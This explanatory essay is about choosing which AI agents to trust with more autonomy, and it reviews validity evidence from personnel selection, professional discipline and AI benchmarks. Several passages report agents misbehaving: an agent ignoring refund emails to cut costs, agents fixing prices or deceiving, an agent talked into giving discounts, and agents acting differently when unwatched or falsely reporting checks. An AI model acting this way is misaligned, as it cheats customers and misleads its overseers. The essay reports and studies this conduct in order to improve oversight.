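# Choosing which AI agents to trust with more autonomy when integrity and judgement cannot be measured directly

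## The decision, the traits and the stand-ins used for them

An AI agent is software, built around an AI model, that answers questions and also takes actions such as looking up records, changing files, sending messages and moving money. Many agents start out under supervision, with a person approving each important step, and eventually someone has to decide which of them may work with less supervision. Employers, medical boards and security services make a similar choice about people. In both cases, the most important qualities, above all integrity and judgement, cannot be judged from any single observation, so decision-makers have to rely on stand-ins such as test scores, records of supervised work and certificates.

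For example, an online retailer might use an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the claim against the returns policy, and drafts a payment and a reply. A clerk then approves or corrects the draft. After some months, the clerk corrects very little, the queue is long, and the retailer must decide whether to let the agent issue refunds without a clerk's approval.

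Keeping the clerk costs wages and is less safe than it looks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a programming tool that, by default, asks users before it runs a command or modifies a file. Users who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A clerk on the four-hundredth draft of the week may also have stopped checking closely. Both of the retailer's options are therefore imperfect, and it can't assume that keeping the clerk is the better one.

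### What the retailer is choosing, and on what evidence

The candidate is the model together with the tools, instructions and safeguards it runs with. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats trustworthiness as a property of the full deployed system, not of the model alone. This matters because small changes around a model can alter what it does. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending-machine business and tries to make as much money as possible. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did much better with its reasoning effort set to "High" than to "Max". The company guesses that the longer reasoning kept filling the model's working memory, so that it had to condense its notes more than twice as often and lost track of things. The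 same model at a different reasoning setting is therefore a different candidate, and results from one setting may not hold for the other.

A *permission* is an action that an agent is free to take, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. The *scope* of a task is the set of actions that the person in charge has authorised for it. Once the clerk steps back, the refund agent has permission to send payments, but the scope of a given ticket is one refund, for one order, to the customer who placed it. A payment to some other account would use the agent's permission but fall outside the ticket's scope. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, notes that security engineers have often treated authorisation as a proxy for trust, assuming that whatever holds a permission will use it predictably. Agents break that assumption, since one with permission to read email can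 use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links.

Three more terms concern the evidence. A *trait* is a lasting disposition, such as integrity, that people infer from behaviour and never observe directly. A *proxy* is something measurable that they use in its place. For the refund agent, it might be the share of drafts that the clerk approved unchanged. The *criterion* is the later outcome that the proxy is meant to predict, such as the number of refunds wrongly paid or wrongly refused in the agent's first year without a clerk. A proxy can easily be a poor guide to both the trait and the criterion. The approval rate measures agreement with the clerk, so if the clerk had stopped reading the drafts by March, the rate for April is weak evidence of the agent's integrity or its later error rate.

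### Five levels of autonomy

*Autonomy* is how much an agent may do before a person must approve or review its work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades autonomy by the role left to the user. The right-hand column applies the scheme to the retailer.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | The refund agent |
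|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on demand; executes nothing that the user has not approved | The clerk works the ticket and calls for a draft |
| 2. Collaborator | Does its share of a joint plan; the user can take over its work at any time | Clerk and agent divide the queue between them |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and acts at length; asks the user for preferences and direction | The agent works the queue and asks how to treat doubtful claims |
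| 4. Approver | Turns to the user only when stuck, or for sign-off on consequential actions | The agent works the queue and stops at payments that need approval |
| 5. Observer | Makes every decision; the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch | The agent pays, and the clerk can read the log |

The retailer's present arrangement is level 4, with every refund on the list of actions that need sign-off. (It would be level 1 if the clerk ran each case and only asked the agent for a draft, although a person approves each refund in both arrangements.) To let the agent issue refunds alone, the retailer could shorten the list, for instance by removing refunds below a certain sum, and stay at level 4, or it could drop the list and move to level 5. The scale is coarse here, since two level-4 agents may differ by thousands of unreviewed payments a month.

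The essay mainly argues that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that this choice is separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can be required to consult its user before each action, while a feeble one with access only to a calculator can run unattended in the background all day. So a better model does not by itself settle the retailer's question. The essay recommends level 4 for large volumes of lower-stakes decisions and holds that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors compound when nobody can step in. Each refund looks like a lower-stakes decision, but the stakes are higher when an agent repeats the same mistake across ten thousand tickets.

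At level 4, somebody also has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, a problem the essay leaves open. It is easy to write a rule based on a sum of money, but harder to write one that catches an ordinary-looking refund that is the sixth from one address in a week. If no rule covers that refund, the agent has to notice that it needs approval.

### Capability, reliability, integrity, judgement

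*Capability* is what an agent can do when things go well, for example matching a blurred photograph of a cracked kettle to the right order. *Reliability* on routine tasks is whether it can do so repeatedly, including when the photograph arrives in another format or the order database is slow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (meaning only that failures stay within bounds). The paper covers 15 models and two benchmarks, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

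Their measure of consistency can differ between equally accurate agents. Testers run each task several times, take the success rate *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Suppose two refund agents each get 90% of tickets right. The first fails on every order that the customer paid for with two cards and on no others, so every ticket has a *p* of 0 or 1 and the agent's consistency is 1. The second fails at random one time in ten on any ticket, so every ticket has a *p* of 0.9 and its consistency is 0.64. The retailer can send two-card orders to the clerk and let the first agent handle the rest alone, but it can't predict which tickets the second agent will get wrong.

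Safety is harder to reduce to a single number. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtract the result from 1, counting a low-severity violation as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation on 1%. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide such rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that agents commonly show this pattern, with most failures benign and some catastrophic.

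None of this covers *integrity*, which is keeping to commitments and reporting truthfully even when an agent would gain by doing otherwise. An agent with nothing to gain from cheating has not had its integrity tested. Andon Labs also runs an Arena version of its simulation, in which models compete. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 over six Arena runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still finished ahead. In one of those runs, Opus 5 wrote that leaving refund emails unanswered saved cash and tokens and brought no obvious punishment. A lack of ability is unlikely to explain this, because the same model set a Vending-Bench record with a mean final balance of $11,182. The setting limits what can be concluded, because it was a simulation, the models were told to make more money than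 their rivals, and every email to management got the same automated reply. Still, a retailer that gives its refund agent a cost target and then stops reading complaints has created a milder version of these conditions.

*Judgement* is acting well where no rule settles the case. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model now well behind the current ones, ran for about a month. The agent quickly found suppliers for a Dutch chocolate milk and refused requests for harmful substances. But staff talked it into offering discount codes, and it gave away items including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. Its instructions were to make a profit, and the excerpt that Anthropic published has no rule about discounts. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were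 staff, the agent agreed and announced a plan to end the codes, but it was offering them again within days. A refund agent will face a similar problem when its policy allows "reasonable exceptions" and a polite customer with a sad story is one day past the deadline.

The terms have no settled meaning, which can mislead a buyer. Qi and colleagues, for example, list "operational integrity" as one of five properties of a trustworthy agent, but an agent could have it and still cheat customers. They use the term to mean that the agent recovers from tool failures, keeps within its budget and leaves a record that auditors can trace.

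### Why nobody can read the traits off directly

Autonomy, by contrast, can be at least partly observed. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores it without running the agent, by inspecting the code that runs it for the impact the agent can have and the oversight it is under. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that code alone misses how agent and user interact, but even on that view a tester can watch the interaction and count how often the agent needs help. Integrity and judgement concern what the agent would do in situations that are rare, hard to bring about or not yet encountered.

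Some of the situations that matter most are rare, so tests can easily miss them. Suppose one refund ticket in 5,000 gives the agent something to gain from a false report. If the retailer reviews 500 tickets at random, there is about a 90% chance that the sample contains no such ticket, and a perfect result then gives no evidence of how the agent would handle one. Qi and colleagues describe the general problem using two distributions, the situations an agent meets in deployment and the situations in a benchmark. An agent's trustworthiness is its expected performance over the first, but testers estimate it from the second, which is narrower and covers rare, serious events least. The retailer cannot simply wait for such events either, since the first one may cause the loss it wanted to avoid.

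The other difficulty is that good conduct can have several causes. The refund agent may have paid every valid claim because it keeps to commitments, because a clerk read every draft, because no target yet rewarded it for refusing claims, or because it lacked the skill to write a plausible false refusal. All four explanations fit its record, but they lead to different predictions about what it will do once the clerk is gone.

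Andon Labs faced this problem with Opus 4.8. The company found none of the deception and power-seeking it had reported in earlier Claude models, though Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors, less often than before. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it seemed to do so to avoid bad consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. If that reading is right, Opus 4.8 is the riskier choice wherever consequences are unlikely. But the evidence for it is only a few excerpts from the models' written reasoning, which is itself behaviour and, like the rest of their behaviour, doesn't show its cause directly. Lower skill may also explain some of the better conduct, since Opus 4.8 was a worse trader and wired roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor did.

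Bad conduct is ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made its shopkeeping agent too willing to give in to requests. It also expected better instructions, business tools and memory to fix many of the agent's mistakes, so what looked like poor judgement may have been partly a lack of this support.

The traits may still be measurable. The retailer can write a few hundred test tickets in which the agent could gain from a false report, tell it in half of them that a clerk will check and in the other half that nobody will, and count the false reports in each. A difference between the halves would be evidence against the first explanation above and for the second. The counts measure behaviour under test. Any conclusion about a trait, or about next year's refunds, is an inference that further evidence can support or undermine (psychologists call the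 degree of support *validity*). The Arena figures of $8.54 and $655 are likewise evidence about the two models' integrity rather than direct measurements of it, and a retailer would have good reason to look at them before choosing an agent for its refund desk.

Four kinds of decision-maker face this inference. Developers set the defaults, as Anthropic did when it made its programming tool ask first. Organisations that deploy agents, such as the retailer, grant permissions for their own business. Regulators set conditions for all businesses, and individual users decide whether to switch off the prompts on their own machines. They can use three kinds of proxy: a test score, a supervised record, and a certificate, which is a third party's statement about the agent, such as the "autonomy certificates" that the Knight Institute essay proposes. The retailer already has a supervised record consisting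 of several months of drafts, each with a clerk's verdict.

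## How hiring and the professions check that a test of character works

Suppose an agent gets through the retailer's few hundred test tickets without a single false report. The retailer still needs reason to think that this result reflects the agent's integrity, or that it predicts how the agent will handle refunds next year. Psychologists have spent decades collecting this kind of evidence about tests for people. Some of it concerns the outcomes that employers and licensing boards fear most, such as theft by staff and misconduct by doctors and lawyers.

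### Four kinds of evidence

An employer can check a typing test by watching people type, but cannot check an integrity test by observing integrity directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, addressed this problem with an indirect method. The tester writes down what should follow if the trait exists and the test measures it: which groups should score higher, which other measures should agree, and what high scorers should later do. The tester then checks each prediction. A failed prediction is hard to interpret, because the test may not measure the trait, the theory of the trait may be wrong, or the study may have been poor. Researchers therefore never validate a test once and for all. They build up support for a particular interpretation of its scores, and may have good support for one interpretation but none for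 another.

Psychologists commonly sort this support into four kinds. *Content* evidence concerns the material in the test. Experienced clerks could read the retailer's tickets and compare them with the temptations of the job. If every ticket lets the agent hide a mistake but none lets it save money by ignoring a complaint, the test covers only part of integrity.

*Convergent* evidence is agreement with a different measure of the same trait. An agent that files false reports on the test tickets should also write summaries that often contradict the log of its actions. *Discriminant* evidence shows that the scores do not follow some other quality too closely. Tests of people often fall short on this. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, cite correlations with cognitive ability of 0.30 for structured interviews, 0.38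 for unstructured ones and 0.48 for tests of job knowledge. An interviewer who believes she is rating judgement is therefore partly rating intelligence. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, complains that nobody can say whether interviews measure personality, ability, integrity, knowledge or some mixture. If the retailer's tickets rank the agents in the same order as a general reasoning benchmark does, they may be measuring the skill of spotting a trap.

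*Predictive* evidence, the fourth kind, links scores to the criterion. In the most convincing design, an employer tests applicants, hires some of them, and compares the scores with what happens later. In a quicker design, which psychologists call *concurrent*, the employer tests current employees and compares their scores with their present performance. The dispute described below centres on this concurrent design.

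### What a correlation of 0.3 looks like

Predictive evidence is usually summarised by the *validity coefficient*, *r*, the correlation between a proxy and its criterion. A value of 0 means they have no linear relationship, and 1 means they have a perfect positive one. Selection tests often have a coefficient of around 0.3, which is easy to overrate.

A correlation (*r*) of 0.3 means that test scores account for 9% of the variation in the outcome being predicted. If both measures follow a bell curve and an employer compares two candidates at random, the one with the higher score turns out better about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 67% for a test with an *r* of 0.5. Among candidates with identical scores, the standard deviation of later results is still about 95% of what it is among all candidates. An employer that hires thousands of people a year gains a good deal from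 such a test, but someone deciding about one candidate learns much less from it.

Correlations with later outcomes stay low partly because many measures give inconsistent results when repeated. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* (Kreiter, O'Shea and colleagues, 2018) pooled 33 studies of traditional interviews, mostly from employment and medical schools, to estimate how closely two complete interviews of the same applicant would agree if the interviewers, questions and days differed. The average correlation was 0.42. A measure's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of that figure, so the maximum for an interview would be 0.65 even if the outcome were measured perfectly. Across more than 100 published results, the corrected correlation between interview scores and later academic, clinical or job success was about 0.29, less than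 half that maximum.

### Nobody sees how the rejected would have done

A medical school has results only for the students it admitted. Among those students, the correlation between test scores and later performance is usually lower than it would be among all applicants, an effect called *range restriction*.

Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, used invented applicants, whose results they could know in full, to show that a test can look less predictive when it is checked only on the people it helped select. They generated 1,000 applicants, each with an entrance-test score, a school grade and a later measure of success. Across all 1,000, the test correlated with success at 0.57. They then admitted the top 20% on the sum of test and grade, as a real school might, and the correlation among those 200 was 0.37.

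Part of the drop arises because good grades could make up for a poor test result. Applicants who did poorly on the test got in only if their grades were excellent, so the two measures, unrelated in the whole pool, had a correlation of −0.71 among those admitted. The good grades offset the weak test results and made the test look less useful than it was. Correcting for this brought the figure back up to 0.40. The rest of the gap arises because the low scorers, who would on average have done worst, are missing. Those who remain have similar scores, so chance and other qualities account for more of the differences in how they do.

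Statisticians can try to undo the damage. The simplest formula, from Robert Thorndike, applies when the school selected on the test score alone:

*r* (all applicants) = *u* × *r* ÷ √(1 + (*u*² − 1) × *r*²)

On the right-hand side, *r* is the correlation among those selected, and *u* is the standard deviation of test scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those selected. If the observed correlation is 0.30 and the school turned away the lower half on this test, the standard deviation falls to about 0.6 of its original value, *u* is 1.67, and the corrected correlation is 0.46. If the standard deviation fell only to 0.9 of its original value, *u* is 1.11 and the corrected correlation is 0.33. The corrected correlation depends heavily on *u*, and many studies have no record of it.

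A better remedy is to find out how rejected candidates perform. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a study of learner drivers in which researchers let people who had failed the theory test take the practical test anyway. The researchers could then hide those practical results, estimate them statistically, and confirm that the estimate was close to the real figure. Medical schools can hardly admit applicants they think unfit just to see how they do. The retailer has more freedom to do this, since it can let a rejected agent draft refunds for a clerk to decide, and it would be wise to keep the results.

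### The revised estimates and the dispute over them

A 1998 table by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter was the standard reference on selection methods for over two decades and has been cited more than 6,500 times. Sackett and colleagues argued that many of its coefficients were too high because reviewers had overcorrected for range restriction. They admitted that they had used the same methods in their own research and taught them to their students.

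As they describe it, reviewers mistakenly applied the same value of *u* to every study they pooled. They could usually get that value only from studies that tested applicants, where selection can severely narrow the scores. But about 80% of the pooled studies were concurrent, according to the follow-up article by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. These studies tested existing staff, whom the employer had already hired by some other means, such as an interview.

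When employers hire based on an interview, the spread of test scores among the people hired narrows only to the extent that interview and test scores are correlated. Sackett and colleagues found no correlations much above 0.50 between different kinds of selection measure. At a correlation of 0.50, the spread among hires is at least 90% of the spread among applicants, unless the employer hires fewer than about one applicant in ten. The right correction for this narrowing is therefore small, and Sackett and colleagues recommend making none when there is no sound estimate of *u*, the ratio of the two spreads.

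The table gives the old and new validity values for eight methods of predicting overall job performance, as the 2023 article reports them. Validity varies between settings, so the last column gives the value that the true validity should equal or exceed in about nine settings out of ten.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Nine settings in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
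| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Situational judgement test (knowledge) | none | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Newer data moved some of the figures, in addition to the new view of range restriction. A later estimate, also listed in the article, puts the validity of cognitive ability lower still, at 0.23. The top-ranked methods are tied to a particular job, which Sackett and colleagues take as support for sampling the work itself over measuring general traits thought to matter for it. Combining methods also recovers most of the loss. When they averaged the validity of every possible combination of five common predictors, it fell only from 0.51 under the old values to 0.47 under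 the new.

Integrity tests have the same average validity as cognitive ability tests, but their results vary more between settings. In about one setting in ten, their true validity would be 0.05 or less (see the last column). A firm that buys an integrity test therefore can't assume that the published average will hold in its own setting.

In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth published an objection in 2023, which Oh, Mendoza and Le developed in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (2023). They agree that concurrent studies lack applicants' scores, but point out that this does not show that the range of scores was unrestricted. Older reviews had found about the same observed validity in concurrent studies as in studies of applicants. Oh and colleagues read this as a sign that selection narrows scores about equally in both, though other differences between the two designs could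 also cancel out and produce the same result. They would still correct for restriction, using the spread of scores from national norms for job applicants and reducing it slightly because the applicants for any one job are more alike than applicants in general.

Kulikowski adds that employers select on cognitive ability even when they never test it. They ask for degrees and hold interviews, which are both related to ability, and people gradually move towards jobs that suit their own ability. He also objects that the old figure of 0.51 was for jobs of medium complexity, while the new one combines all jobs.

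Sackett and colleagues had already answered much of this in their articles. They had allowed for indirect selection, and they calculated that it narrows scores little unless the scores correlate highly with the original basis for hiring. They accept that the correlation will be high when a firm tries out a new version of a test it already uses, but they think such studies are a small share of the existing pool. Practitioners had also told them that they could never reproduce the large older values in their own companies. Oh and colleagues reply that nobody has shown the correlation to be low across the pool, and this point remains unresolved.

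The size of the disagreement depends on what the test measures. Oh and colleagues cite studies in which the spread of cognitive ability scores among staff averaged around 0.70 of the spread among applicants. Correcting for that ratio raises an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.41, while correcting for a ratio of 0.90 raises it only to 0.33. For personality traits, they themselves put the average ratio in the 0.90s, where the correction is small, though they warn against ignoring it. Integrity tests have more in common with measures of personality than with measures of ability, so this dispute matters less for them and is not their largest source of uncertainty.

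### Integrity tests

Employers use two kinds of integrity test. An *overt* test contains direct questions about dishonesty, such as how common employee theft is, whether someone who takes small items should be fired, and whether the candidate has ever stolen from an employer. The rationale is that people who steal tend to see stealing as normal and to excuse it. A *personality-based* test has no questions about theft. It covers dependability, risk-taking, temper and attitudes to rules, which makes its purpose less obvious. Candidates may fake their answers to either kind.

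Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt pooled the evidence on integrity tests in 1993, using 665 validity coefficients and more than half a million data points. After corrections, the tests correlated with supervisors' ratings of job performance at 0.41, the figure Schmidt and Hunter later put in their table. The average correlation with misconduct such as theft, absence and disciplinary trouble was 0.47, with overt tests at 0.55 and personality-based tests at 0.32. In studies that tested job applicants and did not rely on their own reports of their behaviour, the tests predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than theft alone.

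A 2012 review by Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues used stricter rules for admitting studies and kept 104, about half of them from publishers of integrity tests. The corrected correlation was 0.15 with job performance, far below the earlier review's 0.41, and 0.32 with misconduct. The two reviews disagree about the size of both effects, but in both, the tests predict misconduct better than overall performance. An integrity test should do this, because many honest people are bad at their jobs. The 0.31 for integrity tests in the table above measures how well they predict job performance, but a worried employer wants to know how well they predict misconduct.

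The overall correlation of 0.32 covers a wide range. It was 0.42 when the criterion was employees' own reports of their misconduct, 0.15 when it was employers' records, and 0.11 when it was reports from other people. Someone who admits to past theft on a test will probably also admit to theft on a later questionnaire, so some of the 0.42 may reflect only willingness to confess. Records err in the opposite direction because they cover only the misconduct that somebody noticed and wrote down. A thief whom nobody caught counts as an honest employee, which lowers the correlation. The true figure for actual misconduct probably lies somewhere between 0.15 and 0.42, but these results can't establish where.

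The corrected correlation with job performance also differed by source, at 0.27 in research by test publishers and 0.12 in research by others. Publishers may run better studies, or they may leave disappointing ones unpublished, and we can't tell which from the averages. Authors linked to the publishers replied that the review had excluded useful evidence, including laboratory experiments and comparisons of whole workplaces, and had paid too little attention to misconduct. A retailer choosing an agent will often be in a similar position, relying on the developer's own test results, and it would help to ask whether anyone without a stake in the sale has repeated the tests.

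### Situational judgement tests in medicine

Tests of judgement use a different format. A *situational judgement test* describes or shows a difficult moment at work, such as a senior colleague arriving smelling of alcohol, and the candidate chooses from or ranks several possible responses. In some versions candidates say what one should do, which tests knowledge, and in others they say what they would do, which is meant to reveal a tendency. The two versions seem to predict about equally well, since Sackett and colleagues give 0.26 for both.

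Medical schools use these tests because good grades don't guarantee that a student will deal well with patients and colleagues. In one of the longer studies, reported in 2012, Filip Lievens and Paul Sackett followed 723 medical students who, when they applied, had taken a test with filmed scenes of doctors and patients. The scores predicted supervisors' ratings of the students' work as interns seven years later and as doctors nine years later, with correlations of around 0.2. Combining them with cognitive test scores improved the predictions somewhat over cognitive tests alone.

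That is a respectable result over nine years, but the outcome measured was the doctors' job performance. It is not evidence of which doctors would falsify a record or abuse a prescription pad. A candidate can know the right response and still not act on it when doing so requires a personal sacrifice.

### What people did before

Licensing boards have tended to rely on a simpler idea, that people who have behaved badly will do so again. Two research groups, one in medicine and the other in law, tested whether past bad behaviour predicts professional discipline.

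*Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) matched 235 graduates of three American medical schools whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 graduates of the same schools and years who had clean records. Researchers read the student files without knowing which doctors had been disciplined, and rated the seriousness of every negative remark about professional conduct. Of the disciplined doctors, 39.1% had shown unprofessional behaviour as students, against 19.2% of the others. After adjustment for sex, specialty, admission-test scores and failed courses, the odds of later discipline were three times as high for students with such a record (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.8). Test scores and grades also predicted discipline, but less strongly.

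Repeated irresponsibility, such as missing clinics or failing to follow up on a patient's care, had the strongest link to later discipline. Twenty of the disciplined doctors had three or more mentions of it in their files, compared with four of the controls. The adjusted odds ratio was 8.5, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 1.8 to 40. One or two mentions did not predict discipline after adjustment. A history of resisting criticism and failing to improve also raised the odds, roughly tripling them when it was severe.

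An earlier study by the same group, *Unprofessional Behavior in Medical School*, had found nearly the same split, 38% against 19%, in a separate set of doctors who graduated from one of the schools. This agreement makes chance an unlikely explanation. Range restriction may also have weakened the measured link, because students expelled for misconduct never became doctors and could not enter the study.

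Still, an odds ratio of three is less useful than it sounds. Three-fifths of the disciplined doctors had no such record, and nearly one in five of the doctors who had not been disciplined did. In the study's sample, which had two controls for every disciplined doctor, these figures give a correlation (*r*) of about 0.21. Papadakis and colleagues put the national rate of discipline at 0.3%, and at that rate the same percentages give an *r* of about 0.03. Any yes-or-no sign tends to correlate weakly with a rare outcome, which is one reason that correlations for misconduct look so poor beside those for job performance.

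Lawyers are a harder case for the idea. Every American state checks the "character and fitness" of people applying to join the bar, asking about convictions, debts, traffic offences, past jobs and mental health. Levin and two colleagues tested this inquiry in Connecticut, and the study is described in *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (Levin, 2014) and *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (2015). They took all 152 lawyers admitted between 1989 and 1992 who were later disciplined, added a random sample of those who were not, and compared what the two groups had disclosed when they applied. The analysis covered 1,343 lawyers.

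Some problems were clearly more common in the disciplined lawyers' files. Delinquent credit accounts appeared in 23.8% of them and 7.2% of the others, and convictions in 5.6% and 2.1%. The researchers then put all the information into a statistical model and treated any probability above 50% as a prediction of discipline. The model identified two of the 145 disciplined lawyers whose files they could find. A lower threshold would have identified more of them but also wrongly flagged other lawyers.

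The Law School Admission Council's summary *A Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data* (2013) reports that only about 2.5% of the whole group ever faced discipline, so a fact that doubles the risk raises it to 5%. Few regulators would turn away an applicant with a 95% chance of never being disciplined.

Range restriction does not explain this result, because Connecticut refuses only one or two applicants a year, about 0.14%, and the researchers could see how nearly all the others turned out. The data still lack a few extreme cases of the kind a bar refuses. The Illinois bar, for example, refused Matthew Hale, a white supremacist who later received a 40-year sentence for soliciting the murder of a federal judge. Levin points out that nobody can know what he would have done as a lawyer. The files also had gaps. None mentioned discipline for academic misconduct, which is hard to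 believe given how many students admit to cheating. The study therefore tested only what the bar authorities knew, and applicants' full histories might predict more.

It is also doubtful that the signs that did predict discipline reflected character. An applicant from a poorer family is more likely to have debts, to attend a lower-ranked law school and to end up working alone or in a small firm. These lawyers face discipline more often, frequently for neglected files or unreturned calls that support staff in a larger office would have handled. In that case, an unpaid credit card bill predicts discipline because it predicts where a lawyer will work. A retailer could similarly blame an agent's character for a poor record that came from working the messiest queue.

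Closer monitoring can also create a misleading record. Florida conditionally admits some bar applicants, mainly those with a history of addiction or mental illness, and monitors them. Ten of the 44 people it admitted this way in 1998 and 1999 were later disciplined, a rate roughly nine times Connecticut's. Levin notes that monitoring may have exposed misconduct that would have gone unnoticed in other lawyers, and that some of the offences were breaches of the conditions themselves, such as a missed drug test. The examiners may also have judged the risk correctly, and the figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

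### Which signs did best

The medical and legal studies measured different things, but both report how common each sign was among people who were later disciplined and among people who were not. The ratio of these two shares allows a rough comparison across the studies, though it doesn't adjust for other factors.

| Sign on file | Later disciplined | Not disciplined | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated irresponsibility as a medical student | 8.5% | 0.9% | 10 |
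| Delinquent credit account (lawyers) | 23.8% | 7.2% | 3.3 |
| Criminal conviction (lawyers) | 5.6% | 2.1% | 2.7 |
| Suspended driving licence (lawyers) | 13.1% | 5.4% | 2.4 |
| Any unprofessional behaviour as a medical student | 39.1% | 19.2% | 2.0 |

On this scale, the best evidence is a pattern of specific failures that supervisors recorded while the person was doing similar work to the eventual job. A single bad report is no better evidence than a suspended driving licence. Such patterns are rare, so a board that relied on repeated irresponsibility alone would have missed more than nine in ten of the doctors it later disciplined.

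Other research loosely fits this picture. Levin cites a study of internal medicine residents in which those with a low rating for professionalism, or a low score on the certification exam, were nearly twice as likely to be disciplined later. The researchers still called unprofessional behaviour during residency a weak signal, because most of the poorly rated residents were never disciplined. In studies of police officers, those who had left things out or contradicted themselves in the personal history they gave before being hired were more likely to be disciplined later. The personal history is a small sample of honesty in a situation where honesty had a downside, so it resembles the retailer's test tickets more than a questionnaire does.

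The table omits integrity tests because researchers report their results as correlations, but their correlation of 0.15 with employers' records is hardly stronger than the results in the table. For two employees chosen at random, a test with that validity would pick the one with the worse record about 55% of the time.

A sign this weak can still be useful if the decision based on it is mild. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* recommends that boards ask licence applicants about discipline during their training, chiefly so that they can watch the riskier doctors more closely and consider the history if a complaint comes in later. Most of these doctors will never offend, so monitoring them does far less harm than refusing them all licences.

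The medical study suggests an easy improvement for the refund desk. The retailer now records only whether each draft was approved or corrected, which is more like a student's grades than the remarks in the student's file. If clerks added a line on why they corrected a draft, the retailer could distinguish an agent that misread three photographs from one that three times reported checking an order it had never opened. It is less certain how long such a record would stay reliable, because Papadakis and colleagues traced conduct in the same people over decades, whereas an agent's developer may replace the underlying model within months.

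## What current tests of agents' judgement and honesty measure

The retailer can supplement its own test tickets with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers publish with a rule for scoring the answers. Some newer ones are meant to measure whether an agent keeps within its instructions, asks before it acts or tells the truth. To know what a score shows, the retailer needs the same kinds of supporting evidence that psychologists expect of a hiring test, and many benchmarks come with little of it.

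### What benchmark makers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well research on language model benchmarks supports its claims. They narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 down to 445 that introduced a benchmark, then gave 29 experts a fixed list of questions to answer about each.

About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others may be unable to tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. These percentages are approximate because two experts reading the same article agreed only moderately well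 (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52).

Only about 36 of the 445 benchmarks concerned alignment, which researchers usually take to include honesty and harmlessness. Bean and colleagues single out alignment as an area where definitions are often contested. Their review stops at 2024, before the agent tests described below.

### One quality behind many scores

Psychologists have a standard way of writing down the difference between a trait and a test of it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied it to AI models. The *latent factor model* is

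*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of one model's scores on several tests, and *f* is the model's standing on a smaller number of unobservable qualities, called factors. *L* is a table of *loadings*, which show how strongly each factor affects each score. The term *e* covers everything specific to a single test, such as confusing wording or luck.

Suppose scores on the retailer's false-report tickets have a loading of 0.7 on general capability and 0.1 on integrity. If the two factors are uncorrelated and all variables are standardized, capability accounts for 49% of the variance in agents' scores (0.7 squared), integrity for 1%, and *e* for the remaining 50%. The tickets would then be a poor test of integrity even if every ticket described a real temptation. To check for this, the retailer would need several tests of honesty and several of other traits. If the honesty tests measure integrity,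 they should load heavily on a factor of their own, and a reasoning test should hardly load on that factor.

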